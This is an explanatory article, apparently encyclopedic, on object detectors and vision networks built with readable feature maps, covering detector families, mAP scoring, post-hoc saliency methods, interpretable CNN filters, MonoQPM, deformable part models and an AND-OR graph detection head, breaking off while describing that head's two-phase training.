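# Object Detectors and Vision Networks Designed to Have Readable Feature Maps

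## Object detectors, feature maps and two ways of explaining them

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score for each object in it. Detectors find pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, tumours in medical scans and intruders in security video. To get from the image to the boxes, a detector computes millions of intermediate numbers that mean little to a person, so when it misses a pedestrian or labels a dog as a cat, engineers often cannot tell why. Some researchers have therefore built vision networks with an intermediate stage that a person can read, such as a map of where the network found a wheel or a head, and have made the network compute its answer from that stage. Others leave the network unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards. The two approaches differ in how far they can guarantee that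 an explanation is true, and researchers disagree about whether a readable design has to be less accurate.

### From an image to feature maps

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters over these grids. Each filter is a small block of learned weights, often covering 3×3 locations. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The results for one filter form a new grid, called a feature map, that shows how strongly one learned feature responds at each image location. The next layer takes all the feature maps as input, so its filters combine the previous layer's features.

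Many such layers make up the backbone, the first and largest part of a detector. VGG-16, a common backbone in 2015, has 13 convolutional layers and ends in 512 feature maps, each with roughly 2,400 locations for a typical photograph. The last part, the detection head, turns these maps into classes and boxes. Detectors fall into three families, grouped mostly by how they do this.

### Three families of detector

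A two-stage detector first proposes regions of interest, which are candidate boxes that may hold an object of any kind, and then classifies and refines each one. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) computes the proposals from the same feature maps that the classifier uses, which cut the time for proposals to about 10 milliseconds per image. A small network slides over the maps. Each position has nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network outputs an "object or not" score and four corrections, two that move the anchor's centre and two that rescale its width and height. With 2,400 positions, there are about 21,600 anchors, of which about 300 are kept as proposals. For each proposal, the second stage cuts the matching patch out of the feature maps, shrinks it to a fixed size, and outputs a class and a better-fitting box.

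One-stage detectors skip the proposals. The original YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) described in *You Only Look Once*, divides the image into a 7×7 grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. Each cell outputs two boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence, plus one set of probabilities for 20 classes. That makes 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per image. A box's score for a class is its confidence times the cell's probability for that class. YOLO processed 45 images per second, against 5 for Faster R-CNN with VGG-16. But it did badly on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell could predict only two boxes and one class.

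Both designs tend to produce several boxes for one object and usually finish by deleting the duplicates. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, goes through the boxes from highest to lowest confidence and discards any box that overlaps too much with one it has already kept.

DETR, the detection transformer of 2020, does without this step. As Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, it treats detection as predicting a set. The network outputs a fixed number of candidates at once. During training, a matching procedure pairs each true object with exactly one candidate, so a second box on the same object counts as an error. A transformer is a network of attention layers, in which each element of the input takes a weighted average over the others, with weights that depend on their content. DETR's encoder applies attention to the backbone's feature maps. Its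 decoder starts from learned vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from the encoded maps and becomes either one box and class or "no object".

Attention over every location made DETR slow to train. In a comparison in *DS-Det* (2025), DETR needed 500 passes over the training images, while its successor, Deformable DETR, performed better after 50. *ContextShift* (2026) describes Deformable DETR as attending only to a small number of sampled locations. Many newer detection transformers also use the encoder to produce initial predictions. In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025), for example, the decoder only refines the best of these. Design features have also spread between the families. YOLO26, for example, now has a head that outputs one box per object and needs no suppression step.

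In all three families, everything the head receives about the image has passed through feature maps, so they are the natural place for a readable stage. Readable feature maps are a less complete solution for a detection transformer, because its decoder then mixes information from many locations before it predicts a box.

### How researchers score a detector

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a dog measures 100×100 pixels and the detector outputs a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80×100 = 8,000 square pixels and the total area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold.

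Two rates follow from this, which *SFFNet* (2026) defines in the usual way. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that it found. To combine them, an evaluator ranks all boxes of one class by confidence and works down the list. Take a test set with four dogs, on which a detector outputs five "dog" boxes:

| Rank by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
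|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, as Datature's *Mean Average Precision (mAP)* explains. Here it is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The dog the detector missed adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and papers often multiply it by 100.

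A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists the two main conventions. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses a single threshold of 0.5. COCO, the standard benchmark since then, has 80 classes of everyday objects and averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted dog box above, with its IoU of 0.67, passes at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and fails at the other six. A detector that found every object without false alarms but misplaced every box by this much would score 100 at IoU 0.5 and 40 on the COCO average. Real detectors show a gap of about 20 points. *DS-Det* gives scores of 62.4 at IoU 0.5 and 42.0 on the COCO average for DETR with the mid-sized ResNet-50 backbone, and 65.2 and 46.2 for Deformable DETR. The original YOLO's 63.4 is a PASCAL VOC figure at IoU 0.5, so it isn't comparable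 with a COCO average.

Readable detectors have mostly reported COCO averages between 33 and 41, well below the best. In August 2025, *DINOv3* (2025) reported 65.6, and 66.1 when the system processed each image at several resolutions. The system combined a backbone of 7 billion weights with a detector of 100 million. The security company Scylla reports that its December 2025 entry ranks first on COCO's public leaderboard with 66.2. The next entry, from October 2023, has the same rounded score, which is consistent with the remark in *DINOv3* that performance on COCO is mostly saturated. Detectors fast enough for live video score lower. The YOLO26 models of June 2026 range from 40.9 to 57.5, depending on size, and *GTR* (2026) reached 59.4 in September.

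However, a detector that scores near 40 is not necessarily out of date. *LiSA* (2026), a paper from November, still uses two versions of Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, as baselines, and they score 36.7 and 43.7. Both have small backbones and a short training schedule, so experiments need less compute. A readable detector is best compared with its own baseline, the ordinary network with the same backbone and the same training. Its distance from the top of the leaderboard mostly reflects size and training data.

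### Why ordinary feature maps are hard to read

A feature map shows where a filter responds. Labelling a backbone's 512 maps one by one, as wheel, ear or window, rarely works because a filter tends to respond to several unrelated things, and the response to any one thing tends to be spread over many filters.

A small example shows why training permits this. Suppose a network needs two quantities at each location, the strength of evidence for a wheel (w) and for a dog's head (h). It could keep w in one map and h in another, or it could keep A = w + h in one map and B = w + 2h in the other. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input maps, so it can recover w as 2A − B and h as B − A. Both networks then output exactly the same boxes and scores. But in the second network, map A has bright spots on both wheels and dogs' heads, and a person looking for "the wheel map" finds wheels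 in both A and B.

Ordinary training rewards only correct boxes, so it does not favor the tidy arrangement over the mixed one. Replacing negative totals with zero does not rule out the mixed arrangement either, because A and B are never negative. Training may even favor the mixed arrangement. A network may need more features than it has filters, and sharing maps does little harm because only a few features occur at any one place in an image.

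### Explanations computed afterwards

Post-hoc methods either summarize these mixed maps as they are or don't use the network's internals at all. They usually produce a saliency map, an image-sized map of how much each location mattered to an output. Three methods come up most often for detectors.

Grad-CAM, a 2017 method for image classifiers, calculates how much a small change in each feature map would change the score of a class. It averages this over the whole map to get one weight per map, then adds up the maps using those weights. The averaging discards location. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows that, on a detector, the result highlights every person in the picture when the user has asked about only one.

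D-RISE runs the detector on thousands of copies of an image, each with random parts hidden, and scores each region by how well the original detection is preserved when that region is visible. It doesn't need access to the network's internals. With 5,000 masks it takes about three minutes per image, and its saliency maps are noisy.

Zhao and Chan instead propose ODAM, which keeps a separate weight for every location in every feature map and so produces a map for one detected object in about two milliseconds. The same calculation can produce a map for a single coordinate of the object's bounding box.

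Such maps can help explain a detector's mistakes. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that explains the class and each box coordinate separately. When a detector labelled a dog as a cat, the toolkit's map highlighted what looked like a long tail in the striped background along the dog's body, and the researchers blamed the error on that. More recent work explains detectors that also take text as input, for which ODAM's maps lose precision because the network blends words and image. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cuts the image into about 100 patches and searches for the smallest group that still yields the detection. For the text-guided detector Grounding DINO on COCO images, this method beat D-RISE by 23.7% on one test of faithfulness.

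### What each approach can guarantee

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computed. Post-hoc methods have no general guarantee of faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they cannot have one, because an explanation that matched the network's computation perfectly would be the network, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

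This argument applies most directly to a second model that imitates the first, and a saliency map is not meant to be one. ODAM starts from the network's exact gradients, but it then smooths them, drops the negative values and adds hundreds of maps into one, assuming that the output is a weighted sum of the map values. Most detection heads are not that simple, so the values in the heat map do not necessarily add up to the score. Rudin also objects that saliency maps show where the evidence lies but not how the network uses it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same for one photograph of a dog.

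Without a guarantee, researchers have to test the maps. In a deletion test, they erase the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how fast the score drops. In an insertion test, they add those pixels to an empty image and measure how fast the score rises. These tests are useful for comparing methods, but the score may fall only because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers can also randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes. The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) cites a study in which many methods produced similar maps even after the weights were randomised, so those maps cannot have depended much on what the network had learned.

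With built-in interpretability, the network computes its output from readable quantities. For example, a head might score "car" as 2.0 times the strongest response on a wheel map plus 1.5 times the strongest response on a window map. If the responses are 0.9 and 0.4, the contributions are 1.8 and 0.6, and the score is 2.4. These contributions explain the score exactly because the network adds them to compute it. No post-hoc method can explain an ordinary detector's score this exactly.

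The guarantee covers only the steps from the readable stage to the output. It does not ensure that the name "wheel", which a person gave the map after looking at some examples, is accurate, or that a response at one location comes from the pixels at that location. In Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, each 3×3 window on the feature maps draws on a region of the image 228 pixels across, so a bright spot on the wheel may be partly due to the road. Concept bottleneck models are classifiers that must first predict a list of human-chosen concepts and then decide from that list alone. Nguyen and colleagues report that even these models can use shortcuts in the data and bypass the intended meaning of the concepts.

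It also matters whether a quantity that looks readable was meant to explain the detector's output. DETR's attention weights are part of its computation and look good when plotted, but Padmanabhan and colleagues cite evidence that attention is an unreliable guide to which parts of the input mattered. They also complained in 2022 that most detectors with built-in explanations came without any evaluation of those explanations.

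### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. The best evidence for this comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Fixing errors in the data, which the team found because they could read the models, helped much more.

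Images are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages in vision and makes a weaker claim there, that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

The opposing argument is mathematical. Let F be the set of all functions that a network can compute under any choice of weights, and let G be the functions in F that also satisfy some readability constraint. Because every function in G is also in F, the lowest training error in G cannot be lower than the lowest in F. Rudin's own method for finding short rule lists includes this trade-off explicitly. It minimises training error plus a penalty for each rule, so with a penalty of 0.01, one fewer rule can justify a loss of up to one percentage point of training accuracy.

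The argument is correct about the best possible training error, provided the readable network is a restricted version of its baseline. Many readable designs add layers or change the head, and then neither network's set of functions contains the other's. The argument also doesn't show whether training finds the best function in either set.

However, the inequality does not hold for test error, the error on new images, which is what users care about. The function with the lowest training error generally does not have the lowest test error, because it partly fits noise in the training data. For example, a ninth-degree polynomial can pass through ten noisy measurements of a quantity that grows in a straight line, giving it zero training error, while the best straight line misses most of them. But the line usually predicts new measurements better, because the polynomial's bends follow the noise.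 Straight lines are a subset of ninth-degree polynomials, so restricting the fit to a line is a constraint that raises the training error and usually lowers the test error.

Detectors already depend on a constraint of this kind. A convolutional layer must use the same weights at every location, whereas a fully connected layer can use different weights at each one and can compute everything a convolutional layer can. The constraint suits images because a dog looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Ren and colleagues credit it for the small output layer of their proposal network, which has 28,000 weights compared with 6.1 million in an earlier system. They therefore expected less overfitting on small datasets.

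Whether a readability constraint suits images equally well depends on the constraint and the amount of data. Forcing all information through a list of named concepts can lower accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues note, presumably because the list omits things the classifier needs. With unlimited training images, training error and test error would coincide, and the argument from shrinking sets would apply to both. COCO has 118,000 training images, and DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone has 41 million weights, about 350 per image. At that ratio, the theory allows a readable detector to score either below or above its baseline.

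## Convolutional filters trained to respond to one object part

In an ordinary network, a single filter may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed an image classifier so that each filter in its last convolutional layers responds to one part of one kind of animal. The training images have only class labels, not part labels. The design adds a mask, which changes the network's computation on each image, and a filter loss, an extra quantity to minimize during training.

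### The mask

Each filter produces a feature map, an n×n grid of non-negative responses. Each location in the grid has a template, a second grid of the same size with high values near that location and low values elsewhere. For each image, the network finds the strongest response in the feature map and picks the template centred there. It multiplies the two grids element by element and replaces negative results with zero. It passes only this masked map to the next layer.

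The value of a template at d steps from its centre, counting horizontal and vertical steps, is

τ × max(1 − βd/n, −1)

Here τ is a small constant that sets the scale, and β controls how fast the values fall. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4. On a 6×6 map, in units of τ, the value is 1 at the centre, 1 − 4/6 = 1/3 at one step, 1 − 8/6 = −1/3 at two steps and −1 from three steps on. If the strongest response is in the third row and third column, the template is:

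| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Row 4 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 5 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The mask therefore keeps the peak at full weight and its four direct neighbours at a third, and erases the other 31 locations. The values cross zero a quarter of the map's width from the peak, so on a 14×14 map the mask keeps a diamond of 25 locations.

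### The filter loss

The mask only hides a filter's other responses, while the filter loss discourages the filter from producing them. The loss uses an additional negative template, which is −τ everywhere and describes the ideal map for an image without the part. This brings the total for a 6×6 map to 37 templates.

A map's fit to a template is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Ignoring τ, a map with a single response of 6, on a cat's head, scores 6 with the template centred on the head. If the filter also responds with 6 to a paw three or more steps away, the paw contributes −6 and the fit drops to 0. With the negative template, the map with only the head response scores −6, the map with both responses scores −12, and a blank map scores 0.

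The loss converts each fit into a probability, p(x|T) = exp(fit)/Z, where x is a map, T is a template and Z is the sum of exp(fit) over the filter's maps for all training images. The filter loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Every template has the same prior probability p(T), here 1/37, and p(x) is the average of p(x|T) over the templates. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is high when each map clearly fits one template.

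Zhang and colleagues show that this loss equals a constant plus two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about whether a map fits the negative template or one of the others. It is low when the filter responds strongly to images of one category and hardly at all to the rest, so reducing it ties the filter to one category. The second is about where the part is, given that it is present. A map that fits two locations equally well leaves one bit of this uncertainty, while a map with one clear peak leaves almost none, so reducing it makes the filter respond at one place in each image.

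Neither term requires the peak to fall on the same part in every image. This consistency arises only indirectly, because a filter's fixed weights respond to patterns that look alike.

During training, each filter is assigned to the category whose images activate it most. For images of that category, the loss pushes the filter's map towards the template centred on the map's peak, and for all other images towards the negative template. When the trained network is used, the class of an image is unknown, so the network never applies the negative template as a mask. A cat filter therefore still passes on its strongest response to a picture of a dog, however weak.

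### Results on animal photographs

Zhang and colleagues modified four classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16). In each, they converted the last convolutional layer to the new kind and added a second such layer on top. They used three sets of photographs on which people had marked body parts: 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet's detection images, six from PASCAL VOC, and 11,800 pictures of birds from the CUB-200-2011 dataset. They used the part labels only for testing.

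The first test, part interpretability, marks the image regions where a filter's responses are in the strongest 0.5%. The filter's score is the share of images in which the marked region overlaps its best-matching body part with an IoU above 0.2. On the PASCAL animals, the filters' average score rose from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16, from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet and from 0.26 to 0.39 for VGG-S. But an IoU of 0.2 is a lenient threshold, and the test used the masked maps, which can show only one spot.

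The second test measures the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark such as the head. If a filter always marks the shoulder, this distance should vary little between images. The variation, as a share of the image's diagonal, fell from 0.144 to 0.085 for VGG-16 on the 30 animals and from 0.137 to 0.076 on the birds.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task:

| Task for VGG-16 | Ordinary network (%) | Readable network (%) |
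|---|---|---|
| One animal or not, 30 ImageNet animals | 98.58 | 96.67 |
| One animal or not, six PASCAL animals | 98.66 | 95.39 |
| Bird or not | 98.91 | 96.51 |
| Which of the six PASCAL animals | 89.71 | 91.60 |

On the yes-or-no tasks, the readable VGG-16 lost two to three percentage points of accuracy. That is a large loss for such easy tasks. On birds, the error rate roughly tripled, from 1.1% to 3.5%. The readable AlexNet lost less, between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

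The readable networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones at choosing among six animals, and the smaller networks gained most. VGG-M rose from 81.9% to 88.0% and VGG-S from 78.2% to 86.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier. But the readable networks also had one more convolutional layer than the ordinary ones, which may explain part of the gain.

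### Separating the mask from the loss

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the work and tested the components separately. On the PASCAL animals, the variation in peak location for VGG-16 was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.125 with an extra ordinary layer, 0.094 with the mask alone, and 0.096 with both the mask and the loss. The mask therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the top layer, presumably because the mask below has already reduced each map that layer receives to one spot.

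The loss makes more difference before the mask is applied. It raised the share of a filter's total response that fell inside the area the mask keeps from 37% to 57%. The mask deletes the remaining 43%. The loss also makes filters more specific to one category. In one version of VGG-16, filters trained with the loss responded about 12 times as strongly to their own category as to others, compared with three times when the network had only the mask.

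The researchers then named the filters by hand. In the network for cats, 56% of the filters responded to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth, so a reader can tell that the network relies on the face and makes little use of the body. Some filters covered areas that have no name, such as half of a head. The readable networks were also slightly more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

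Even when the feature maps are readable, the fully connected layers after them are hard to follow, because they combine all the maps and the weight of each map differs from image to image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* that for any single image these layers amount to one weighted sum, which makes it possible to calculate how much each filter, and therefore each body part, added to the score. To describe the network's general behaviour, they grouped images with similar weights into a tree. At the tree's coarsest level, with four or five typical patterns per category, the estimated contributions of VGG-16's filters overlapped with the true ones by only 0.21 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match.

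### Obstacles to using the method in a detector

These networks output a class but no bounding box. For the yes-or-no tasks, Zhang and colleagues cropped each animal out of its photograph using a hand-drawn box. The filter loss also assumes that an image contains only one object. A street scene with five pedestrians should produce five peaks on a head filter's map, but the mask would delete four of them. The assumption is more realistic inside a single region of interest, but they did not test that.

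Parts that appear twice on one object cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that a repeated pattern is a texture, not a part. They suggest that the left and right eyes could have separate filters because their surroundings are mirror images. Separate filters are less plausible for the two wheels of a car seen from the side, where the mask would keep whichever wheel gave the stronger response.

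Tying each filter to one category also leaves fewer filters per category as categories are added. Dividing VGG-16's 512 filters among the 80 classes of COCO would give each class about six.

The 2018 paper leaves out residual networks, the family that includes DETR's ResNet-50 backbone, and describes the filter loss as incompatible with their skip connections. These connections repeatedly add earlier feature maps to later ones, so one map contains the responses of several filters.

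Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed some of these restrictions by replacing the templates with groups of filters. Their loss rewards filters in the same group for producing similar maps across the training images and penalises similarity between groups. An algorithm regroups the filters after each pass over the images. Without a template confining it to a compact spot, a group's response can follow the outline of a bird's head or cover the sky. Shen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but again only for classification.

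### MonoQPM and features with several meanings

The filter loss avoids mixed meanings by giving each category its own filters. In networks with many categories, the categories usually share features, and a shared feature often responds to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) allows this during training and splits the features afterward.

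They start from QPM, a readable classifier that Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) introduced. With a ResNet-50 backbone, QPM keeps 50 of the 2,048 final feature maps and averages each over the whole image. Each class's score is the unweighted sum of five of these averages. An optimisation program picks the 50 features and assigns five to each class. It favours features that correlate with their classes, avoids near-duplicates and never gives two classes the same five. The researchers then retrain the network with these assignments fixed.

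Classes are easy to compare in such a model. Rottweiler and Doberman, for example, share four features and differ in one, which responds to the head. When a photograph of a Doberman did not show its head, QPM labelled the dog a Rottweiler. Anyone who knew which features were assigned to each class could have predicted this error.

But with 200 bird species, each feature serves 20 classes on average, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it serves 100. Few visual properties are common to 100 classes, so a feature tends to respond to several. MonoQPM leaves the weights of the trained network unchanged and splits each feature in four steps:

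1. Collect the correctly classified training images of all classes that use the feature. For each image, record the share of locations with a response above zero in every map of the earlier layers.
2. Compress this list to one number per image. Principal component analysis keeps the main directions in which the images vary, and linear discriminant analysis finds the single direction that best separates the classes.
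3. Fit the numbers with one bell curve, then two, and so on. Choose how many to keep with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for each extra curve. Each curve represents one concept.
4. Assign a class to every concept that accounts for enough of its images. With two concepts, the threshold is 25%.

One feature of a bird classifier split into two concepts, one for white seabirds such as gulls and one for sparrows. The parakeet auklet belonged to both, divided 66% to 34% between them.

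To classify an image, MonoQPM first computes QPM's scores. For each feature, it keeps the concepts that include the highest-scoring class and switches the others off, so a photograph of a sparrow no longer raises the scores of gulls. The winning class keeps all five of its features and its rivals can only lose, so the top prediction never changes. MonoQPM's accuracy is therefore the same as QPM's, for which the 2025 paper gives these figures:

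| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | QPM (%) | Concepts per feature in MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 86.6 | 85.1 | 2.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.1 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.2 | 4.9 |

To check the splits, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPM on birds and cars together, and it used many of the same features for both. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every case, with three convolutional backbones.

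The true meanings are unknown for ordinary datasets, so the researchers tested whether splitting makes the classifier more useful. The classifier output a list of candidate classes, long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Features that wrongly raise the scores of unrelated classes make the lists longer. At a rate of 88% on ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as QPM's. However, a simple alternative that only groups similar classes achieved most of this improvement on ImageNet and did better than MonoQPM on Stanford Cars. With a second way of building the lists, only MonoQPM improved on QPM for ImageNet. The shorter lists show that separating unlike classes helps, but they are weaker evidence that each concept is a single visual pattern.

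MonoQPM's explanations are also circular, because it infers which concept is present from the class that scored highest. If QPM misclassifies a sparrow as a gull, MonoQPM will display the gull concept. Norrenbrock and colleagues mention reading the concept from the network's internal responses as a possible improvement.

The method worked less well on the Swin Transformer, probably because the on-off record in the first step depends on negative values being set to zero, which that network does not do. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested MonoQPM only on classification. A detector would need a different final stage, because averaging each map over the whole image discards the locations a detector uses to compute its boxes.

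## A region-based detector that divides each box into parts

The part filters and concepts described so far belong to classifiers, but detectors used readable parts before deep learning. Until 2013, the leading detectors were deformable part models, which found an object by finding its parts. Deep detectors replaced them, and in 2019 two researchers tried to add readable parts to deep detectors.

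### Deformable part models

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, describe the design. A model of a person has a root filter, which covers the whole body at low resolution, and eight part filters, which cover smaller areas at twice the resolution. The filters take in histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of how strongly edges run in each direction within small patches of the image. Each part has a rest position relative to the root and a "spring", a cost that grows with the square of the part's distance from that position. With the root at position p₀, the score is

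score(p₀) = R₀(p₀) + Σᵢ max over pᵢ [Rᵢ(pᵢ) − costᵢ(pᵢ, p₀)] + b

Here R₀ and Rᵢ are the responses of the root filter and of part filter i, and b is a constant. Suppose the head filter's response is 1.5 at its rest position and 2.0 one step to the left, and the spring penalty for one step is 0.2. The detector then places the head one step to the left, where it adds 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 to the score instead of 1.5. A class usually has several such models, for example one for bicycles seen from the side and one for those seen from the front, and the detector uses the highest score.

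A person can understand almost all of how this detector works. It outputs the position of every part, and the parts' contributions add up exactly to the score. The filters can be drawn as pictures because their weights correspond to edge directions. In the person model, one part sits on the head and another on the right shoulder.

But people chose these names after looking at the result. Training uses only bounding boxes, and nothing requires a part to match an anatomical one. The algorithm first places the eight parts over the areas where the root filter has its largest weights. It then alternates between finding the best part positions for the current filters and refitting the filters to those positions. For some objects, it is unclear what the right parts would be. Felzenszwalb and colleagues give the example of a sofa.

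The parts also made the detector more accurate, raising average precision for people in the PASCAL VOC 2007 images from 0.31 to 0.42. The system won the VOC detection competition in 2008 and 2009.

### Why deep detectors dropped explicit parts

Researchers had doubts about the parts before deep learning. Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012), in *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, sorted the training objects of each class into 15 groups of similar appearance and trained a model for each group. Without the movable parts, this detector scored 30.9 mAP on VOC 2007, close to the 32.3 of the original with parts. Objects within a group were already well aligned, so the parts had less to correct, but adding them still raised the score to 34.6.

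R-CNN, the ancestor of Faster R-CNN, was a bigger setback for deformable part models. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. It replaced HOG with features from a deep convolutional network and scored 53.7 mAP on VOC 2010, compared with 33.4 for the part models.

In principle, a detector could have combined deep features with explicit parts. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried this and found that the parts had become nearly redundant:

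| Features | mAP without parts (VOC 2007) | mAP with eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| Deep features | 43.3 | 44.4 |

A third version had no explicit parts and replaced each value in the deep feature maps with the largest value in the 3×3 window around it. It scored 45.2, higher than the version with parts. Girshick and colleagues suggest that the deep features already act as parts. Some of the 256 feature maps responded to cats' heads or people's faces, and taking the largest nearby value allowed for small shifts, as the springs had done. Detectors therefore still used part-like information, but it was spread over hundreds of unlabelled maps.

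### The AND-OR graph

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, who invented deformable part models, named "visual grammars" as their ultimate goal in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*. In a visual grammar, a part can consist of smaller parts and can take alternative forms. The researchers moved towards this goal gradually because richer models are harder to train and had often performed worse than simple ones.

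An AND-OR graph is one way to write down such a grammar. *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (2023) gives the example of a clock, which has hands and a frame and numbers. It has two or three hands, and the numbers are Arabic or Roman. Choosing one option at every "or" describes one particular clock.

Wu and Song (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures*, put an AND-OR graph into the detection head of Faster R-CNN. The usual head divides each region of interest into a grid of 7×7 cells, strings all their features into one long list and passes the list through two fully connected layers. Wu and Song's head first chooses a way to cut the grid into rectangular parts. Their graph has three types of node:

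- A terminal node stands for one rectangle of cells, used as a single part. Every possible rectangle has one. In a 3×3 grid, a rectangle can span the columns in six ways and the rows in six ways, which makes 36 terminal nodes. A 5×5 grid has 225 and a 7×7 grid has 784.
- An AND-node stands for one way of cutting a rectangle into two smaller ones.
- An OR-node stands for the choice between keeping a rectangle whole and cutting it in one of the possible places. For a full 3×3 grid there are five options: no cut, two vertical cuts and two horizontal cuts.

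For each region of interest, the head then works in five steps:

1. Every terminal node has its own small set of feature maps, for example 20. Pooling each map over the node's rectangle gives 20 numbers that describe the part.
2. A value network of two fully connected layers takes in the numbers from all terminal nodes and gives each node a value between 0 and 1. These values weight the parts' features.
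3. The head works up from the smallest rectangles. An AND-node averages the values of its two pieces, and an OR-node takes the value of its best option.
4. The head then works down from the whole region, following the best option at each OR-node. The result is a parse tree, and the terminal nodes at its ends are the chosen parts.
5. The head sets the features of all other terminal nodes to zero and passes the result through a further fully connected layer, which feeds both the class and the box predictions.

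In a region with only two cells, the value network might assign 0.5 to the whole region, 0.9 to the left half and 0.3 to the right half. The AND-node averages the halves to get 0.6. Because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, the OR-node chooses the split, and the explanation shows two parts. If the right half's value were only 0.05, the average would be 0.475 and the region would stay whole, even though the left half's value was still 0.9.

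A cut in a parse tree means that the two pieces have a higher average value than the whole, not that each piece matters. In the example, the right half, with a value of 0.3, stays in the explanation because the parts of a parse tree always cover the entire region, including any background inside the box.

The number of possible trees grows quickly with the size of the grid. Even a 3×3 grid allows 1,241, although some of them produce the same set of parts. Each detection is shown with only one tree, which a person can read quickly.

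### Training in two phases

The training images have boxes and class labels but no part labels, so the network must learn which cuts are useful from its detection errors alone. At the start of training, its weights and its choices at the OR-nodes are random. Parts outside the chosen tree do not affect the output, so training would not improve them, and a part first chosen by chance could keep being chosen.

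Wu and Song therefore train the detector in two phases, which they call folding and unfolding. During folding, the first half of training, the head uses all terminal nodes without choosing a tree, so every part is trained. During unfolding, it chooses a tree for each region and uses only the parts in that tree.

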